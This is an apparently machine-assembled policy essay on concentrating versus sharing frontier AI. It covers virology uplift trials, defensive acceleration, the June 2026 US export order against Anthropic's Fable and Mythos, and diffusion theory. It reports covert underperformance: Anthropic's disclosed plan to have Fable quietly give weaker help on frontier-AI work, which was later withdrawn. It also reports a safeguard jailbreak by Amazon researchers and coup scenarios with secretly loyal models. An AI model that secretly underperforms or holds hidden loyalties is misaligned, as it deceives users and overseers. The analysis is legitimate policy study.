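Models do very well on written tests. Jasper Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. In a 2025 Anthropic test, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards.

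Laboratory results have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Two groups attempted laboratory tasks representing steps in a virology workflow, one with access to language models and the other with only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

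This trial is the best evidence against the claim that a chatbot can turn a novice into a bioweapons expert. But so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less success with AI) to 2.62.

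The models in the trial are also more than a year old. No model had completed AISI's The Last Ones when the trial took place, and models now break into the much harder Zero Energy. Models may not have improved as fast in biology, since they cannot practise laboratory work the way they can practise hacking, but a null result from 2025 is weak reassurance about the models of December 2026. We can also learn little from trials with novices about people with some scientific training, who may be more dangerous if AI fills the gaps in their knowledge.

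B4 is therefore weaker for biology than for hacking. If AI does help attackers, giving everyone the same model won't produce a vaccine in time. The timing of open releases suggests that a limit on access would last only a few months, which would help only if governments used the time to build defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. None of these defences requires the public to have a model that can help design a virus.

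### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the strongest general case for spreading defensive tools in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his approach d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He argues that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier. People can live safely without a powerful central authority where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped it stay independent. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong protector, who may then abuse the power.

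Buterin concludes that societies should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence, such as software that developers can mathematically prove correct, better ventilation, and the crowd-written notes that correct misleading posts on X. This responds directly to the argument for concentration, because a society with good enough defences can accept that many people have powerful AI. It does not have to assume, as A4 does, that the few who would otherwise hold it will behave well. Better defences are also a more attractive answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world than universal surveillance.

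The difficulty is whether defenders have enough time to prepare. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses AI that many people train together on their own computers without a central coordinator. It suggests that governments may not need to intervene if such models lag well behind the frontier and society can build sufficient defences. Sufficient defences are harder to build in biology.

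To address the timing problem, Buterin suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that the world might need a way to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. This would be drastic, but it would restrict everyone at once rather than leave a few companies with the strongest AI.

Another difficulty is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in a browser helps the browser's developers and anyone who wants to attack its users. Air filters and finished software updates are much safer to spread because they offer little to an attacker. Buterin's argument therefore supports spreading defences more clearly than it supports publishing the weights of every model that could help build them.

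Tiered access appears to let a company give defenders useful help without giving all of them a complete hacking tool. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, its safeguards blocked 46 at the Defense Access level, which covers work such as analysing malicious software, according to The Hacker News. At the Red Team level, for authorised testers who imitate attackers, they blocked none and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. But the company also decides who counts as a defender, so defenders depend on it in the way Buterin wants to avoid.

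### Where sharing protects people

Sharing capable AI probably protects people who use actively maintained software that updates itself, such as phone operating systems and web browsers, because the developers can fix flaws centrally and send the fixes to every user. Giving those developers the strongest models a few months before everyone else is better still, and Project Glasswing attempts this. Open-source projects should also get money to pay people to check the models' findings and write fixes. Otherwise, volunteers like Stenberg get more work and their software becomes little safer.

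Wider access to hacking models probably does more harm than good over the next few years for organisations that rely on old hospital equipment, factory controls or networks that nobody monitors. But withholding the best closed models gives these organisations only a few extra months, and cheap open models are already good enough to attack many of them. Replacing or isolating the equipment would protect them from attacks using either kind of model.

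In biology, there is a good case for sharing vaccines, clean air and disease monitoring as widely as possible while restricting the abilities most useful for making weapons. The benefit of those restrictions is uncertain because nobody knows how much today's models help people in a laboratory. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models, and including people with some biological training, would be one of the most useful ways to find out.

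## Who oversees those who hold the capability

Companies and officials decide which models are too dangerous to release, which scientists may use them and who counts as a defender. Premise A4 is that they will use this position properly. Its hardest test so far came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models three days after their release.

### Companies, governments and citizens

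A company can oversee the people who use its model, a government can oversee the company, and citizens can oversee both. Citizens do this through elections, legislatures, courts and the press, and, as customers, by taking their money elsewhere.

Concentrating capability makes it easier for companies to oversee users and for governments to oversee companies, but it may make it harder for citizens to oversee either. If a handful of executives and officials control the strongest models, they can decide who gets access through a phone call or a private letter. Everyone else may have no documents to read and no comparable model to check what the company and the government tell them.

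Concentration doesn't have to have this effect. Much depends on whether the important decisions ever reach a court or a legislature.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called too.

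According to an official, the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was foreign, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

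Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until 1 July, the day after he lifted the controls on both models.

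Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several concessions the company had made by then. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged ordinary programming work more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to its strongest models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

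### The dispute over the trigger

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead emphasised the jailbreak and said Amodei had refused to fix it. Citing a single unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* a suspicion that a China-linked group had already got into Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion.

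These accounts could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Fixing a jailbreak in Fable wouldn't remove a Chinese group that already had access to Mythos, and banning foreigners wouldn't stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak.

Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious. It says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic has an interest in the jailbreak being seen as minor, but the government has not published a technical assessment that outsiders could compare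 with Anthropic's.

If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Officials might reply that the model's dangerous ability was reason enough to control it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes this approach from controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do. He takes the broader approach seriously because a government can't take back an ability that has spread. That argument is much stronger for published weights than for Fable, which Anthropic could withdraw at any time. Waiting another day for better evidence would have risked a day's misuse and perhaps some distillation.

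### What the shutdown showed

The shutdown is strong evidence for A2. Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone less than five hours after the letter arrived. No government could have switched off Kimi K3 for everyone once Moonshot had published the weights. If Fable really had been helping people attack power grids, the speed of the shutdown would have mattered a great deal.

It is much weaker evidence for A4, because the government could act this quickly without explaining itself. The Commerce Department published neither criteria for which models need a licence nor a process for a company to get the requirement lifted. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for both in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and who in the administration decided when Fable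 could return.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules for such letters didn't require it.

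The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, whereas he restricted foreigners from every country. It is also unclear that Anthropic exports anything, because people who use Fable receive only its answers, never its weights. The department could argue that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from those answers. But the rules don't treat showing a program's compiled code to a foreigner in America as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it.

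Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government had a plausible case for controlling the weights, and perhaps dangerous answers, but he is less sure about a ban on all foreign use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to the remote use of American technology, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover such use.

Citizens did exercise some oversight. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Lutnick sent it, more than 100 security experts asked him to lift the restrictions, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued. But the restrictions ended after private negotiations between Anthropic and the government, and we can't tell how much this pressure helped.

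#### The effect on allies

The EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer from Anthropic in early June, and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the access was for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The 26 June exemption then covered only American organisations. Foreign safety institutes also lost access, even though Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

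ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) collects reactions to the export control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared dependence on a few AI models to the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. European politicians renewed calls for European models and more computing capacity, and India had a similar debate.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models as well. But a cyber defender in Brussels who loses a tool halfway through a job is harmed just as much if Washington was worried about someone else. Europeans also can't vote out the officials responsible. For them, A4 means trusting a foreign company and a foreign government they have almost no control over.

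### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the government made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

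The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, a number Quartz (2026) attributes to Bloomberg. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. OpenAI complied but objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), warning that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners, and should not become the default.

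CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This was a better way to control a model than the Fable order, because the public waited about two weeks for something it had never had, and no business had its work interrupted. But it was harder for citizens to oversee. When a source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). If there was no decision, there is nothing to appeal and no official to question about it.

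OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best model. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that even Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that departing from a pro-innovation strategy was dangerous.

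RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that companies are more exposed to this kind of pressure when each negotiates alone and no common standard exists. They may also be willing to go along with it, because being a trusted government partner can bring contracts and an advantage over rivals. Such a company might be easy for the government to oversee but still be a poor check on it.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable

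Companies also have discretion over what their models do for each customer. When Anthropic launched Fable, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier AI, without telling the user. Willison quotes the passage, which mentions infrastructure for training large models and the design of AI chips, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable's other restrictions, including those against distillation, were visible to users.

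Anthropic justified the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 on safety grounds, saying that recent models can speed up their own development. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers were still furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said concentrating these abilities slows science.

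The company apologised within about a day and said it would send such requests openly to a weaker model. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, and that a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer honest users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation. The trade-off is real, but customers can't correct for bad advice if they don't know it is bad.

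The quick reversal is some evidence that customers can hold a company to account. However, they knew about the limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and they could switch to other companies' models.

The episode also strengthened an older complaint about gated access. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. He has also argued for regulating what people do with AI instead of the technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in November 2025 that America was losing its lead in AI research because its big laboratories no longer shared their ideas, while Chinese ones did.

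Konwinski's argument supports publishing research more directly than it supports publishing weights, and Ng's comparison of AI to a motor is a poor fit for a model that can also design the bomb. But their suspicion of the gatekeepers is reasonable. A company that blocks rivals for safety reasons may behave exactly like one that blocks them for profit, so outsiders need a way to check a company's motives without relying on its own account of them.

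### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before. Anthropic sued, and the two were still in court in early July. Chatham House noted at the time that the company's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign targets despite the dispute.

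The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. We don't know who is right, but clear, published criteria for the order would have made it easier to find out.

People who worry about state surveillance may be glad that a company said no, but they should be less comfortable with an arrangement in which company executives decide what an elected government may do with the most powerful software available. Another company might refuse for worse reasons, or not refuse at all. A June directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, so a company that sets such limits now risks losing government business.

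If Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model, its refusal might have prevented these uses altogether. Because it has rivals, the Pentagon could look elsewhere. Competition therefore stops a single company from vetoing the state's plans, but it also means that citizens can't rely on one company's refusal to protect them. A law against the surveillance would protect them whichever company supplied the model.

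### Using AI to seize power

The worst failure of A4 would be for a holder to use AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need for many people's cooperation. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed.

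Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make such refusals irrelevant. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone inside a company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model could pass this loyalty on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons on a scale that would otherwise take a very large staff.

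None of this has happened, and today's models can't replace an army. The argument depends on abilities that may be years away, or may arrive suddenly if AI speeds up its own development. But monitoring of the kind described under A2 would not prevent such a scenario, because the danger comes from the people who run the monitoring. Fable's hidden limit, though far more innocent, showed that a company can make a model treat some requests differently without the user noticing.

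Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check for secret loyalties, and ensuring that no small group has sole access to the strongest abilities. They don't conclude that companies should publish every model's weights. Several companies, the legislature and the courts could have access to the strongest abilities without the public having it too. This would reduce the risk from a few holders without giving the same tools to every criminal, so it is a more convincing remedy than open weights for the most dangerous abilities.

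#### One Western project or several

Some supporters of concentration would go further and merge the leading American projects into one. Hadshar and Davidson examined this idea for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

Merging the Western AI projects into one would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work, but it might also alarm China into moving faster. A single project could get better security with the government's help, though it would be a more valuable target for spies. Its clearest disadvantage is that nobody else in the West would have comparable AI to check it with, and it would probably be closely tied to the US government. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that merging would be bad overall because of this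 concentration of power, but they were very uncertain.

The events of June support their guess. Amazon, not the government, found the jailbreak. Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor depended on being able to run the same test on other companies' models. Customers who lost Fable could use GPT-5.5. With a single project, no rival could have reported the problem, provided models for testing the government's claim or served the customers. But a company without rivals might have been more willing to pause its model when officials first asked.

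### Dissidents and the governments that watch them

People living under repressive governments have the least reason to trust whoever holds the strongest models. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, a non-profit that supports dissidents, argues that they need AI that no government or company can monitor or switch off. With Fable, for example, Anthropic keeps records for a month, may ask for a government ID, and bars use from within China. Each of these safeguards helps against misuse, but together they exclude Chinese activists almost completely.

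An activist can run a small open-weight model on a laptop without anyone else holding a record of it, although police can still seize the laptop. Many of the best open models are Chinese and avoid subjects that Beijing censors, but users can retrain them to discuss those subjects. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and published the result, which it could do only because the weights were public.

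Repressive governments can download open models too. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to debug a Chinese surveillance tool. The operators said the tool could send reports on protests in the West to the Chinese security services. It appeared to run on a version of Llama. OpenAI discovered it only because the operators also used ChatGPT, a closed model.

Restricting open models would probably hurt activists more than the Chinese state, which has its own developers. A poorer government that can't train or buy a good surveillance model is a harder case, because a free one might significantly expand what its police can do.

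### Binding a few holders by law

Defenders of concentration can answer many of these worries by pointing out that courts and legislatures can control a few holders more easily than many. Congress could require a handful of companies to tell users about every restriction, or forbid them to help with domestic surveillance, but it could not enforce either rule on everyone who has downloaded Llama.

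The same legislature could also bind the officials. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting frontier models. Days before the Fable order, Amodei had called for something similar, including protection against political favouritism. The EU already has a version of this. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under a published law, whereas the American threshold for voluntary testing before release is classified.

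But these rules have to exist before an emergency. Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days, and the lawsuit against them began on the eleventh day. An official can impose a restriction that short, get concessions for lifting it, and lift it before a judge rules. A4 would be easier to believe if officials had to give a court their reasons and evidence within a few days of taking a model away.

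## National strength as what citizens can produce

When Fable went offline in June, companies lost a tool their staff were using. According to the argument for distribution, such losses damage national security. Premise B1 is that national strength rests on what citizens can produce, and B2 is that what they can produce comes to depend on capable AI. Economists and historians have studied B1 for generations, but the evidence for B2 is only a few years old.

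### How output becomes security

A government pays for its armed forces and intelligence agencies out of what its people earn, and small differences in growth add up. If two countries start with economies of the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2%, the first has an economy about a third larger after 30 years. At the same tax rates, it can spend about a third more on defence.

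A country also needs factories and skilled people, because it can't always buy weapons once a war has started. American industry built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War. Ford built thousands of the heavy bombers with staff who had learned mass production by making cars.

Productive countries also find it easier to recover from shocks and attract allies. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete for AI's net benefits, meaning the gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with failures has an advantage. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* measures technological power partly by whether the best engineers want to build companies in the United States and whether allied governments adopt American standards.

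These links mostly work over decades, so a larger economy is little help in a crisis that ends in a month. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who developed the main theory behind B1 and B2, accepts this limit. He told a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) that his argument concerns long-run growth and applies less to military power or control of supply chains, where being first may matter more.

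### Ding's theory and its rival

Many scholars of international relations explain a country's rise by its "leading sectors", new and fast-growing industries that it dominates. A country that invents a product first can export it at monopoly profits until others copy it, and reinvest those profits. Ding told The Wire China that this theory almost treats a country as a firm with a new phone to sell. A government that accepts the theory will fund elite research, guard its discoveries and worry about who holds the most patents.

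Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. His theory starts with general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he says these keep improving, have uses in many industries, and need other inventions before they deliver their benefits.

The third trait makes them slow. When factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own power source and owners rearranged the factory floor, as Ding explains in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). In an interview reproduced in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he says electrification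 did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

No country can keep such a broad technology to itself for that long, so the advantage goes to the country with the most people who can put it to use. Ding thinks ordinary engineers matter more than famous inventors. The engineers' work raises productivity across many industries, the economy grows faster than rival economies for decades, and the government can turn that growth into military and diplomatic power.

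#### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding's first case is Britain between 1760 and 1840. A new process in the late 1700s made wrought iron cheap, but iron goods were not a large share of British exports. The main benefit came after about 1815, as iron machines spread through other industries, according to Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). France also produced many of the period's breakthroughs, but Britain had the advantage because more of its people understood applied mechanics.

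Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, although Germany was stronger in science and Americans went there for doctorates in chemistry. American firms were quicker to adopt machine tools, which cut metal and wood precisely enough to make interchangeable parts for products such as rifles, sewing machines and bicycles. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory with little connection to industry. The Morrill Act of 1862, which funded a practical college in every American state, helped produce engineers who knew both theory and industrial practice.

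Japan's case best separates the two theories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, so leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States. Its output per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, but it never took the lead. Ding argues that this was because Japanese businesses, particularly in services, were slow to adopt computers. The education ministry controlled the software curriculum, and strict immigration rules kept out foreign programmers.

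#### What the critics say

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to Ding's book. David Kang thinks that Japan was never likely to overtake a country with a much larger population, and that its failure to reform its economy explains its decline better than slow computerisation does. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person.

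Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population uses up much of what it produces. China's economy was larger than Britain's when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore measures power by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person. Ding puts China's economy at about 65% of America's, which makes its output per person about 16% of America's. By Beckley's measure, China has roughly a tenth of America's power. That seems far too low for a country that builds many more ships than America, so power must also depend on what a country makes.

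Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the more serious criticism that Ding does not say in advance which kinds of training will work, which makes it easy to credit whatever system the winner had. Ding admits that the institutions differed from case to case, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but says they all spread engineering knowledge widely. He also tested the theory statistically on computerisation across many countries, which helps because three historical cases are too few to settle much.

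His record on AI itself is mixed. He told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind, and AISI now measures the gap in months. The theory is about adoption, however, and he rated China much lower on adoption than on invention. He divided the measures in a 2020 innovation index into those two categories. China's average rank was about 14th for invention and 47th for adoption, while America's was 12th and 27th.

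### How many people and firms use AI

The United States builds most of the strongest models but is not the heaviest user of them. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, when 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI, ranking the country 21st of 147. The share in the United Arab Emirates was 70.1%.

This supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it, but it is some evidence against his view that America is especially good at using new technology. He could reply that the figures count someone who asks for a recipe the same as an engineer who rebuilds a production line. Microsoft also bases its estimates on data from its own products and adjusts for what the data doesn't cover, which probably makes the estimates less reliable for China.

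AI adoption varies widely by firm size and country. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones. Across firms of all these sizes, it ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70% said their firms used AI. Ding told UBS in a June 2026 interview that he would discount such surveys, because firms interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He prefers to look at whom firms hire and how much they pay to run models. But more than 80% of the executives surveyed reported no effect on productivity or employment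 over the previous three years.

### What experiments show about productivity

Effects are larger in experiments on individual workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices resolved roughly a third more, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the weaker writers gained most. In trials with 4,867 programmers at three companies, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for junior staff.

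If AI helps less skilled workers most, a country that reserves it for experts loses much of the benefit. But AI doesn't always help them most. In a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of them an AI adviser and found no average effect. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, which an AI that can't observe the business may not help with.

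AI can also slow experts down. The research group METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well, though they believed it had made them faster. The sample was very small, and the tools later improved so much that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the experiment hard for METR to repeat. Their reluctance is itself some evidence for B2.

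Individual gains have been slow to reach firms and countries. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time and had almost no effect on earnings or hours. The larger gains may be delayed, as they were when factories replaced the steam engine with a single electric one, or the gains may simply be small. It will be hard to tell which for some years. The experiments that measured individual gains mostly used models far weaker than today's, so they probably understate what AI can now do for a worker.

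The evidence therefore supports a cautious version of B2. AI already makes many workers more productive, and a firm that does not use it may fall a few per cent behind. The evidence does not yet show that a whole economy without AI would fall far behind, as an economy without electricity would have by 1930.

### American and Chinese policy on adoption

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines both theories. Its opening says America is racing "to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. But it identifies slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It proposes places where firms can test AI under lighter rules, standards for industries such as health care, and training for workers, and it encourages open-weight models and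 the export of American AI. It sets no national target for how many firms should use AI.

Ding welcomes the attention to adoption but compares the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient is bleeding out. He objects to the administration restricting foreign students and reducing support for universities and community colleges, which in his theory supply the skills adoption depends on.

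In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets in its "AI Plus" policy for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices: more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It did not say clearly what it would measure. A December plan for manufacturing, issued by eight ministries, specifies individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles, as Harvard researcher Hao Chen explains in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen, co-author of “China’s Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy”*. The central government sets the direction, local governments compete to follow it, state funds invest in the firms that apply AI, and large manufacturers agree to try the results.

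This system has spread solar panels and electric cars quickly, but Chen notes that it also leads to reckless investment and too many factories. Ding doubts that the system suits AI. A government can order a railway and accept the losses, but a small firm will keep paying for software only if the software makes it money. He also points out that censorship rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to release language models to the public.

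Beijing is trying to spread the use of AI while keeping political control of it, and the outcome matters to the dispute over concentration. If this succeeds, it will show that national output can rise without citizens having much say over the technology. If small Chinese firms ignore the targets, that will be evidence for Ding's view that diffusion works better when the people who use the tools make the decisions.

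### If AI speeds up its own development

Ding's theory assumes that rivals have decades to catch up. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that they may not. It proposes that the United States and its allies use chip controls and action against distillation to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic expects this lead to compound, because more computing power allows more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and AI increasingly helps build its successors. It also expects an army to be able to use a new AI capability within weeks. A country 18 months ahead at the right moment could then gain a decisive advantage before most of its factories had changed how they work.

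Ding responds in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through transport, communications and logistics. He thinks people and organisations would still slow the spread of self-improving AI. His example is a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing any code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI. A whole economy would have to make similar changes.

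Ding also jokes that transformative AI is always two years away, which is a weak argument after the progress of 2026, including the Zero Energy result. Hacking is an exception to slow diffusion, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it runs. But to benefit from the same model, a hospital still has to change its records, procedures and staff training. So Anthropic may be right about cyber power and Ding about the wider economy.

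The greater danger to Ding's theory is that AI could do the reorganising itself. If a model can redesign a factory's work and supervise the result, a country no longer needs a wide base of engineers to benefit. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI, by replacing workers, differs from earlier technologies in this way. B1 would then be weaker too, and citizens might lose leverage over the state. In 2024 Ding said neither his view nor the fast one was definitively wrong.

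Even a decisive lead over China would not require keeping AI from Americans. Anthropic wants democracies to adopt AI faster, and it concedes that China could make up for having weaker models by using them sooner and more widely. Broad access conflicts with keeping a lead mainly because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival can collect those outputs by hiding among ordinary customers, as Anthropic says Alibaba did. That risk justifies checking large or suspicious accounts, but not denying the public access.

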